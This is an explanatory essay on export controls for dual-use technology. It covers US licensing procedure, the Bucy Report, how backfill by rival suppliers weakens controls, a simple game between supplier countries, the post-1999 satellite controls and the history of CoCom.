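# Export controls on dual-use technology when suppliers compete, from the Cold War embargo to AI chips and models

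## How export controls on dual-use technology work

An export control requires a firm to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. States use these controls to keep sensitive technology from rivals, who look for ways round them. In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and prominent Americans tried to get round the ban with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The United States set up its modern system in 1940 as a wartime measure and turned it against the Soviet bloc at the end of the decade. In 1949 it and its main European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran a common embargo until 1994. American controls now also cover the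 chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

An export control binds only the sellers it covers. When one country's firms refuse an order, the buyer can try a seller in another country, a middleman or a smuggler, so the effect of the refusal depends on what the buyer can get from them.

The difficult cases concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Weapons come under separate rules. US law defines dual-use about that broadly. Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, defines it slightly more narrowly, as things created primarily for civilian purposes that can also be used to develop or enhance military equipment. Read literally, either definition covers lorries and office computers, so governments work from a control list that sets technical thresholds, such as how precisely a machine tool cuts or how fast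 a chip computes. Most of the argument about what to control is about where to set those thresholds.

### One export, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US controls on dual-use exports. An American firm that wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a factory abroad first compares the machine's specifications with the BIS control list. If the machine exceeds the threshold for that destination, the firm needs a licence.

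An export can also need a licence because of who the customer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence, including exports that would otherwise not need one. The list covers organisations by name, so a listed company can try to buy through an unlisted affiliate. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates, then paused it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

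The firm now applies for a license, naming the buyer, any intermediaries and the intended use. BIS screens the names against its watch lists and can refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approval, denial or return without action. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, describes this process. The departments have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The statutory limit for the whole procedure is 90 days.

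A licence often carries conditions, for instance on who may use the machine and for what, but these are not always final. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed on them. The officials had found out by accident while searching old cases for precedents. BIS admitted doing so in five of the seven cases and replied that the conditions merely repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the transaction.

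After delivery, an official may visit the factory to see whether the machine is there and how it is being used. According to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau made 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. The review before shipment therefore relies almost entirely on documents. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, so there was roughly one check for every seventeen applications.

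Licensing screens exports rather than banning them. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). For many exporters the wait matters more than the risk of refusal, because a foreign competitor may deliver sooner. The average case took 38 days in 2023 and 62 in 2025. BIS calls the 2025 average expeditious because it is well under 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60. In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's site (2026), senators instead compare it with the 2023 average and cite reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. Staffing probably explains part of the longer-term trend. BIS processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the division that reviews them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

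### Products, machines and know-how

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy Report, argued that the United States was protecting the wrong things. The Pentagon task force behind it, led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and asked in each case what a foreign buyer gains from a sale.

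The Bucy task force found that a buyer gets little from a finished product beyond its use, because taking it apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and manufactures such products. A machine that makes products is worth more, especially what the task force called "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine on a production line where everything else is general-purpose. A country that already has the rest of the line needs only that machine. Know-how, by which the task force meant the detailed practice of designing and manufacturing, is worth the most because it lets a country build a whole range of products and then improve on them. The seller also cannot withdraw know-how once it has taught it, though it can stop supplying machines or spare parts.

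The report ranked seventeen channels by how much technology they transfer. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, along with joint ventures and licences that include extensive teaching. Plain product sales, commercial literature and trade exhibits came at the bottom. Channels ranked higher when the seller taught the buyer more actively. Engineers who answer the buyer's questions for several years pass on far more than a set of drawings does.

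Bucy's task force wanted controls to preserve the United States' lead time, and did not expect to keep any technology from the Soviet Union for ever. When both countries were improving the same technology in small steps, it reasoned, the gap would narrow despite controls, and exporters might as well sell a product once it would bring the buyer little. But the United States should withhold every key element of a technology in which it had made a jump that the Soviet Union had not. In return, the task force wanted a much shorter list of controlled products and quick approval for most product sales. It also had little faith in a buyer's signed statement of intended use, because a machine that can make military parts can do so whatever the buyer has signed, and a seller who polices its own customer has every reason to overlook a violation.

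The argument rests on the judgment of panels, not on measurement, and the report calls its ranking arbitrary. Many panel members were executives of exporting firms, who would benefit from looser product controls. In the argument's favor, four subcommittees from quite different industries produced nearly the same ranking.

Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* reports that Congress endorsed the recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979. But the shorter list did not follow. The Defense Department listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, and the journal article *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that shifting the focus to know-how made controls wider. Officials can at least try to distinguish civilian computer buyers from military ones, but knowledge of how to make computers has both civilian and military uses.

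Know-how can also cross borders without a physical shipment for customs to inspect. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) expect denial to fail for technologies that consist almost entirely of software, and to be more likely to work where hardware depends on a few sources of a critical part. US law tries to control know-how shared in conversation by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Yet in October 2022 BIS and other agencies exempted certain releases of advanced computing and chip-making technology to Chinese nationals in the country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

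The Bucy report allows an exception to its ordering for products with significant military utility of their own. An AI chip is plausibly a modern example, because it teaches its owner very little about making chips but works equally well for any owner.

### Whose firms a control binds

A supplier country can impose a control alone (a unilateral control) or agree on it with other suppliers (a multilateral one). The United States has always done both. Wallerstein and Snyder note that from the start it controlled many items beyond the CoCom list, particularly those in which it held a near monopoly. A unilateral control makes most sense for such items because buyers have few other sources. For other items, its effect depends more on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the control. Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing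 officials consider foreign availability.

Agreements between suppliers differ in how strictly they bind their members. CoCom worked by consensus. A member that wanted to sell an item on the common list needed the others to agree to an exception, so any member could veto another's export, and in practice it was usually the United States that did. Members of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keep common lists and exchange information, but its *Initial Elements* (1996) make each decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

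When a Wassenaar member refuses a licence for a sensitive machine, it tells the other members within 60 days. The buyer can then place the same order with a firm in another member state, whose government may approve it. If the deal is essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, the second government must also notify all members within 60 days, but the machine may already be running by then. This duty applies only to the more sensitive part of the dual-use list. According to Grimmett, the United States proposed banning this "undercutting" in 1999, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the change.

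Much of Wassenaar's looseness comes from its membership. When CoCom ended, it had 17 members, most of them in NATO, and they shared an adversary. Wassenaar now has 42 members, including Russia, and under its founding text it is not directed against any state. It decides by consensus, so Russia can hold up new entries on the control lists. China has never joined. The United States has turned instead to smaller groups and bilateral deals, and in 2025 its trade agreements with several countries included commitments to align export controls. But the Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that US controls still differ from those of allies, particularly on chip-making equipment.

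If other governments will not agree to restrict exports, a country can try to bind their firms directly through extraterritorial controls. American law, for example, requires foreign firms to get permission before re-exporting American goods to a third country. It also covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

The foreign direct product rule goes further. It can apply to an item made abroad with no American parts if the foreign firm used certain US technology or software, or if the essential equipment in its plant derives from such technology. The firm then needs a licence from BIS to send the item to a destination or customer that the rule specifies. For example, a chip made in Taiwan with American equipment may need a licence before it goes to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List.

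Bucy's task force thought the re-export rules of its day were weak, because other governments disliked enforcing American policy and the United States could prosecute only American firms. The newer rule gives the United States more leverage, because a chipmaker that defies it risks losing the American machines, software and servicing it depends on. That leverage lasts only until the firm can replace them, and each use of it gives the firm a reason to look for replacements. Using it also damages goodwill among allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that extraterritorial controls on allies caused political crises within American alliances during the Cold War.

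### Four measures of success

People who disagree about whether export controls work are often talking about different results. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Denial: the buyer does not get the item, or anything that does the same job, in the period that matters.
- Delay: the buyer gets it later than it otherwise would have.
- Extra cost: the buyer pays more, whether in middlemen's margins, in poorer substitutes or in a development programme of its own.
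- Effect on capability: the buyer's armed forces or industry can do less than they otherwise could.

Governments ultimately care about the last, and the other three matter mainly because they lead to it. Controls can achieve one without another, as when they delayed Soviet microelectronics without denying the technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The Soviet Union still put integrated circuits to military use, and soon after Mountain's estimate the CIA reported that it was catching up faster than expected because enforcement was weak. Mountain was judging his own programme, but Gallagher and colleagues find a similar pattern in later efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which slowed determined buyers and seldom stopped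 them.

The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* cites Defense Department studies that put the extra cost in dollars. They estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology that controls denied it. Matching the Soviet gain would cost the United States another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion. Both ends of this second range are exactly 14.6 times those of the first, so it appears to be the same estimate multiplied by a constant rather than additional evidence.

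Each of these measures requires a comparison with what would have happened if suppliers had sold freely, which nobody can observe. The size of a technological lead does not show how much the controls contributed to it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union trailed mostly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading technology, including technology it had already obtained. If so, it would have lagged without any embargo, and the controls might account for much of a five-year gap or almost none of it. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study the article treats as authoritative, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

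Official statistics give only a partial picture of how export controls work. The National Academies found that the categories on the American control list did not match those in the trade figures, so nobody could calculate how controls affected American exports. An approval rate of 85% is also hard to interpret, because firms that expect a refusal may never apply. Smuggled goods appear in the record only if the smuggler is caught.

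Gallagher and colleagues observe that denying countries a technology has spurred them to develop it themselves. A control can therefore hold a buyer back for some years but leave it with a stronger industry of its own later, in which case whether the control seems to have worked depends on the year in which it is assessed.

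## What happens when one supplier refuses and another sells

How long a refusal holds a buyer back depends on how fast other suppliers can replace the missing goods. In a hypothetical case, suppliers A, B and C, each in a different country, sell a buyer 60, 25 and 15 machines a year. A's government then stops its sales, leaving the buyer with 40 machines a year from B and C. If B and C can raise their output by 40% a year, they could deliver 56 machines in the first year, 78 in the second and 110 in the third, more than the 100 the buyer originally bought. From then on, the control no longer limits the buyer's supply, and A has lost its 60% share of the market to its competitors, much as the American firm Caterpillar lost Soviet orders to Japan's Komatsu.

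These replacement sales are usually called backfill. Until backfill is complete, the buyer goes without a total of about 126 machines, equal to fifteen months of its normal purchases. That shortfall could be decisive for an army that expects a war next year, but it is a minor problem for a country building up an industry over two decades.

The example assumes that B and C have to build more machines. If they also sell to customers elsewhere, they can divert machines from those customers to the buyer at once, and A can sell to those customers instead. Nobody needs a new factory, the buyer faces almost no shortage, and A loses little. If B and C do have to expand, they may hesitate to build a factory for orders that A could win back as soon as its government lifts the controls.

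If instead only A can make the machine, no other supplier has any output to increase by 40%. The buyer has to use something worse, smuggle, or wait until somebody develops an equivalent, which takes engineering as well as factory space. In an intermediate case, B and C build their machines around a part that only A makes. If A can forbid them to re-export the part, its refusal stops all 100 machines until B and C find a way to do without the part.

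Gallagher and colleagues argue that the more widely an advanced technology has spread, the more parties have to join a control for it to work. Whether those parties will join is a separate problem.

### A game between two suppliers

Suppose that two countries can each supply everything the buyer wants. A country that sells alone earns 4, and if both sell, each earns 2 (the numbers are again invented). Each country also suffers a security loss from any sale, because the buyer gets the technology whoever supplies it. The table gives the net result for each country.

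| What the countries do | Security loss of 6 | Security loss of 3 | Loss of 3, plus a penalty of 3 for selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one sells | seller −2, refuser −6 | seller +1, refuser −3 | seller −2, refuser −3 |
| Both sell | −4 each | −1 each | −4 each |

With a loss of 6, a country that sells alone does worse than if it had refused. So if each country expects the other to refuse, both refuse, and neither has a reason to change. But a country that expects the other to sell will suffer the loss anyway, and can at least earn 2 by selling too. Both selling is therefore also stable, even though it leaves each country at −4.

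With a loss of 3, a country that sells alone ends at 1 instead of 0, and one that sells alongside the other ends at −1 instead of −3. Each therefore sells regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end at −1 when they could have had 0 by both refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because a country that is certain the other will refuse still does better by selling.

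A penalty of 3 on selling makes refusal the better choice whether the other country sells or refuses. A penalty between 1 and 2 makes selling first unprofitable, but a country that sees the other selling will still follow, so the two countries are back to having to trust each other to refuse.

The more threatened a country feels, the less it needs to trust the other to refuse. Let *L* be the security loss and *p* the probability that the other country refuses. Without a penalty, refusing is worth −*L*(1 − *p*) on average and selling is worth 2 + 2*p* − *L*, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than 2/(*L* − 2). That probability must be above one half if the loss is 6, but only above one fifth if it is 12. If the loss is below 4, selling is better even when the other country is certain to refuse.

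Governments often disagree about the threat, and this makes things worse than either column suggests. If one country has a loss of 6 and the other a loss of 3, the second sells in any case, and the first, knowing this, sells too. A less worried supplier can therefore lead a more worried one to sell. The more worried country can try to persuade the other that the danger is greater than it thinks, or penalize it for selling. The American foreign direct product rule, with its threat to cut foreign firms off from American machines, works partly as such a penalty.

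The game is crude in at least two ways. A second seller in the game adds nothing to the danger, but in the supply example A's refusal left the buyer short for a while, which is some reason to refuse even when others sell. The game also has only one round, whereas suppliers who face the same choice every year can respond to a sale by selling too, if they find out about it.

The political scientist Lisa Martin found in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that other states were more likely to join sanctions when the leading country visibly bore costs and worked through an international institution. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) similarly argues that American leadership in CoCom depended partly on the United States keeping to the common rules. Both fit the game fairly well, because a country that gives up its own sales gives the others a reason to believe that it will go on refusing,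 which raises *p*.

### Measuring backfill

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) models the trade-off between income and security in a world made up of the American, Chinese and remaining economies. In the model, a government taxes exports of a dual-use good more heavily when a large share ends up with the rival's military, and less heavily when the good comes back inside imports. For illustration, the paper assumes that of each dollar of American chips sold to China, about 20 cents reach the Chinese military and 10 cents return to American buyers in electronics. The case for a high tax weakens if China can easily replace the chips, for the same reason that A's refusal achieved little once B and C had caught up.

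In Alekseev and Lin's model, fitted to military spending in 2018, the best export policy for the United States acting alone raises its military strength relative to China's by only 1.7%, while China could gain 2.1% by restricting its own exports. When the United States and its allies set export taxes together, the American effect becomes three times as large as China's. Reshipment through third countries more than halves these effects, even though the model assumes that the detour doubles the cost. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the model covers a single period, in which China can buy elsewhere or produce more but can't develop new technology.

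Other countries don't automatically step in when the United States refuses to sell. Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, studied trade between pairs of countries since the Cold War and found that relevant American sanctions were associated with lower dual-use exports from third countries to the target. The correlation doesn't show why. The third countries may have feared Washington, shared its worries, or found that a sanctioned economy had less money to spend.

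*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between Chinese firms that had imported goods covered by a 2007 BIS rule and firms that had imported only goods dropped from the draft. The rule required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to a military use in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, and BIS dropped 18 after a review, leaving 59 under control.

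After 2007, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the second group's. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. Other foreign suppliers did not fully make up the loss, because if they had, the second figure would have been near zero.

There are two reasons not to read this as 55% denial. BIS had considered availability from other countries when it decided which products to drop, so the goods that stayed on the list were probably harder than average to find elsewhere. And import figures miss whatever the firms bought from Chinese producers. Liu and colleagues find that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods applied for more than four times as many patents in the relevant technologies as before. (The starting point was tiny, about 0.02 applications per firm a year. They also had to identify the suppliers from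 tax invoices of 2014, so some firms may be in the sample because they had already developed a replacement.)

The importing firms responded too, raising their spending on research and development by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The patent result holds up when the economists match each firm with a closely similar one, but the spending result is no longer statistically significant. Patents don't show that the firms could build working machines, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the firms made lasting gains in productivity. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% over the study period.

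Putting a company on the Entity List is a harsher measure than controlling particular goods. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced the suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had put on this and similar lists. The companies lost American suppliers but found enough Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers barely changed. Revenues rose at non-American firms that already supplied them, especially firms from countries allied with the United States. The researchers give Dutch chip-making machines as an example. They call this evidence of backfill suggestive, which seems right because the figures cover those firms' total revenue, not just their sales to the listed companies.

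Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that a listing cuts a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its employment by 33%. Judging by solvency ratios, they find that it does not make the firm more likely to fail. A listed firm can have as many suppliers as before and still lose revenue, because the new suppliers may not be good enough for it to make its best products. But Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed firms moved business into new, unlisted companies. If many did, part of the 58% was transferred to those companies rather than lost.

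A country that refuses to sell can lose more than the sale. Crosignani and colleagues find that the share prices of affected American suppliers fell by 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a loss of about $130 billion across 156 firms. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. In the next three years these firms did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries, and they also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared the goods would be passed on. The Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) reports a similar spillover from the American controls on Russia in 2014, which reduced affected firms' exports of other products and to other destinations.

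It is less clear whether this weakens the refusing country's technology. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in investment, and CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which covers 30 leading chip companies, found no substantial evidence of harm so far. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors accepts that companies lost sales but argues that this matters less than a company's position against its foreign competitors. On that view, the serious damage comes when a foreign firm takes the order, which is an argument for blocking the foreign firm as well. The United States tried something similar with satellites.

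### Commercial satellites after 1999

The United States treated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, then moved them to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts how Congress reversed that change. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, and both later paid heavy fines. Members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's ballistic missiles. They blamed the looser satellite rules, although the violations mainly concerned the rockets, and passed a law that returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list in 1999. This put their export under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations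 (ITAR).

The United States was the only space-faring country that controlled all commercial satellites as munitions, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). It was also the only one that controlled the re-export of foreign satellites because they contained American parts. It was therefore like supplier A in the case where B and C depend on A's part, and it tried to use that part to stop their sales.

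Europe looked for ways to do without American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts that needed an export licence. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA says that the European Union also subsidised its own component makers to replace American ones, and that smaller American suppliers left the business. In a later Commerce Department survey that Hoffner cites, 257 respondents said that American rules had encouraged foreign organisations to avoid American space products or design systems that did not need them.

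The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed much of this decline to ITAR. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported that Alcatel's share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and estimated that American manufacturers had lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999. Part of that estimate comes from satellite executives, who had an interest in looser rules.

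Hoffner thinks the story is overstated, and his best argument is that the dates don't fit. The industry's figures count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. So the high American share of 1996–98 came largely from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005, too late to explain much of a decline that ended that year. The American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force.

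The satellite industry had other problems at the same time. Satellite makers' worldwide revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today (2000), but the new rules were too recent to have caused much of that fall. The magazine said that the controls were certainly hurting American firms but that it might be impossible to tell by how much. The telecommunications crash then bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Meanwhile, governments in Europe, Japan, China and India were building up national satellite industries, which CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* emphasises as a cause of the American decline.

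The timing does not rule out some effect from the controls. A customer who wanted to avoid American paperwork could have ordered an ordinary European satellite in 1999, and that order would have appeared in the figures from about 2002. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales. Even allowing for some exaggeration, ITAR probably lost exporters a good deal of business but was not the main reason for the fall in market share.

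Building satellites without American parts also proved harder than the advertising implied. The State Department found that the most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained such parts all along, because several American suppliers had neglected to get licences. Some of the apparent European backfill was therefore unlicensed American technology. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had scrapped the whole ITAR-free line.

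China lost access to American satellites and to the business of launching them. Chinese rockets had carried out 7 of Iridium's 21 launches between 1997 and 1999. China could still buy and launch some European satellites, and it kept developing its own. It launched a test satellite for its BeiDou navigation system in 2000, and Lewis notes that its Long March rockets became among the most successful in the world. In his view, the controls did nothing to hold China back and deprived the United States of useful intelligence, because dozens of American experts had previously been able to inspect Chinese rockets at launches.

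That may go too far. Hoffner leaves open how much the controls slowed China, and China's later success doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how fast it would have moved with American help. The Departments of Defense and State concluded that controls stricter than other countries' brought no security benefit where foreign suppliers offered equivalents. But they warned that ordinary commercial satellites could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications, imaging and jamming capabilities, and they wanted to keep the more advanced satellites on the munitions list.

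Congress let the government move most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list in 2014, on the condition that the embargo on China stayed. The embargo covers any significant American content, even inside a foreign satellite. Sales to allies became easier, but a European manufacturer that wanted to launch a satellite from China still had to build it without American parts.

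## CoCom: the common embargo and its exceptions, 1949–1994

Customers who disliked the American satellite rules could turn to Europe, because no other government had adopted those rules. The United States had tried to keep the Soviet bloc from switching suppliers in this way by bringing the other suppliers into a common embargo. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. It had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland stayed outside to protect their neutrality, although Swiss and Swedish firms made some of the goods CoCom restricted.

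### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's founders negotiated in secret and may never have written their agreement down. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the arrangement as most likely a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules that the members adopted unanimously. Several European governments had doubted that the embargo was legal, and a treaty would have forced them to defend it in parliament. West German officials still thought in 1979 that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because the French in particular would not acknowledge it publicly.

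Diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris all year. They kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods, and argued mostly about the industrial list, which held the dual-use items in three grades. Members could not sell items in the first grade without an exception. They could sell items in the second up to a set quantity, and items in the third if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. CoCom never published the lists, but anyone could work out most of the industrial list from the American control list, because it marked the items that only the United States controlled.

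CoCom's decisions required every member's consent but were not legally binding. The committee could not punish a government that ignored a decision, and each government policed its own firms under its own laws. A member could also declare that its national interest required a sale the others had rejected. A State Department official counted only about a dozen such declarations in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them at the highest political level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

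American executives told OTA that French, West German and Japanese firms flouted the rules, often with their governments' connivance. Their evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the Toshiba affair had not yet happened. West German and French officials thought that competition kept firms fairly honest, because a company that had turned down an order would watch for a foreign rival about to fill it. Washington relied less on competitors to watch one another. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States was the only member to control re-exports.

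### What the United States conceded

At first the United States had a lot of leverage. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid, and the threat had lost much of its force.

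No president ever cut off aid under the act. It let aid continue if the president found that stopping it would clearly harm American security, and a CoCom exception gave him grounds to find this. In the early years, exceptions were partly a way for Washington to avoid punishing its allies. The State Department did publish the details of the allies' sales every year, which may have discouraged some of those sales.

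Washington also accepted much shorter lists. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, according to a count by Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre that OTA reproduces. Galeev and Sastry note that the early lists even included typewriters. After the war, the European members pressed for a list limited to strictly strategic goods. The members cut the list by about a third twice, from 265 items to 170 in 1954 and from 181 to 118 in 1958, and it later settled at around 150. Cupitt and McIntyre pieced these numbers together from national lists and interviews, and one entry can cover far more trade than another, but cuts this large probably loosened the embargo in practice.

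In terms of the two-supplier game, the allies thought the security loss was smaller than the United States did. The United States therefore settled for a common list of goods the allies agreed were dangerous, and controlled the other goods it was worried about on its own. American firms lost sales whenever an allied firm could sell something they could not.

CoCom did not embargo gear-cutting machinery for Soviet vehicle plants, so foreign firms could supply it without CoCom's approval. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) recounts how President Nixon nevertheless turned down an American company's application three times before letting it export 311 comparable machines in May 1971. Some officials had hoped to trade the licence for Soviet help over American prisoners in Vietnam, but the Soviet Union publicly rejected any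 such link. GAO could not establish why Nixon eventually approved the export.

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, with tighter restrictions than those on the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry describe it as a punitive response to Chinese intervention in Korea, whereas CoCom was meant for a long technological competition. The Soviet Union was then China's ally and could pass on whatever it was allowed to buy, so the extra restrictions cost Western exporters sales without reliably keeping the goods from China. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would treat China like the Soviet Union, and most other members followed. The United States could veto an exception to a common rule, but it could not keep the rule in force once Britain had stopped applying it. It maintained its own embargo on China until the early 1970s.

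By then aid no longer explained why the allies stayed in CoCom. Wallerstein and Snyder trace the allies' interest to NATO's decision in December 1952 to put the quality of its forces before their size. Because NATO relied on better weapons, it had its own reason to protect its technological lead. Japan, which was not in NATO, had a more practical use for the embargo. If China pressed it to sell ships or machinery of clear strategic value, Japan could cite the CoCom list as its reason for refusing.

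### Exceptions

An exception allowed a single sale of an embargoed item. A firm applied to its own government, which put the request to the other members at a weekly meeting in Paris. U.S. officials reviewing a request considered the item's specifications, the buyer and its intended use, and whether the buyer could get the item from outside CoCom.

The members approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. American prices rose by about 80% in between, so the real increase was more than tenfold. The number of approvals averaged about 500 a year in 1971–73, reached 1,646 in 1975 and then fell by roughly half, while the average approved sale grew from about $110,000 in 1975 to more than $250,000 in 1977. The table gives the figures from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, excluding pending requests.

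| Year | Requests | American requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | $214 million |

American exporters made about two-fifths of the requests and received close to half of the approvals, although the United States had a reputation as the strictest member. OTA attributes this to computers, which made up between half and two-thirds of approved exceptions by value from 1973 to 1977. For many models, an American firm was the preferred or only supplier.

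That account must be incomplete, because American firms received only 26% of the approved value in 1977. Even if they sold only computers that year, other members' firms must have sold more than half of the computers by value. Some of those sellers may have been European subsidiaries of American companies, but by then the Soviet bloc could clearly buy computers from more than one country.

The committee refused 101 requests in these four years, none of them from the United States. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. The committee stopped more than it refused, because governments could withdraw requests they expected to lose. Withdrawn requests in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than all the approved ones, and nearly all of that was in allied requests. Withdrawn requests in 1977 were worth only $9 million, so a few very large orders probably account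 for the difference.

A firm could also lose its order if the answer came too late. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions available, but the American review passed through several departments and often took longer. Some officials in Washington did not know the deadlines. Allied businessmen suspected that the United States was stalling their sales to help its own firms. Some in France complained that members blocked one another's most advanced products until they could make the same products themselves.

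A similar suspicion arose when a West German company lost a $600 million nuclear power plant project at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, and Bonn announced in March 1976 that the project was over, officially because of a disagreement about electricity for West Berlin. Many Europeans thought the American firm Westinghouse had wanted the business, although if CoCom kept a German reactor out of the Soviet Union, Westinghouse would have had trouble selling one there too.

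Allies could use the veto as well. In 1978 the United States asked to sell a laser with welding equipment to the Soviet vehicle maker ZIL. Another member refused because Washington had just blocked that member's request to sell ZIL the same kind of equipment. The American company then applied to send the laser without the welding accessories, and received its licence in 1979. According to GAO, the accessories did not need a licence, so ZIL may have ended up with the complete system anyway. The other member could retaliate because both requests had to come before the same committee.

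Poland's attempt to buy technology for making integrated circuits gives a rare indication of how much the embargo raised a buyer's costs. Nixon dropped American objections to the sale in March 1972, against the advice of the Defense and Commerce departments, and a firm in another CoCom country won the contract. It was the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc. American visitors later saw American equipment in Polish plants, but GAO could not link any particular firm to its diversion. Polish officials said they would rather buy from the United States than second-hand at possibly twice the price, and that they could get any equipment they really wanted. They had an interest in saying so, since they hoped to buy directly.

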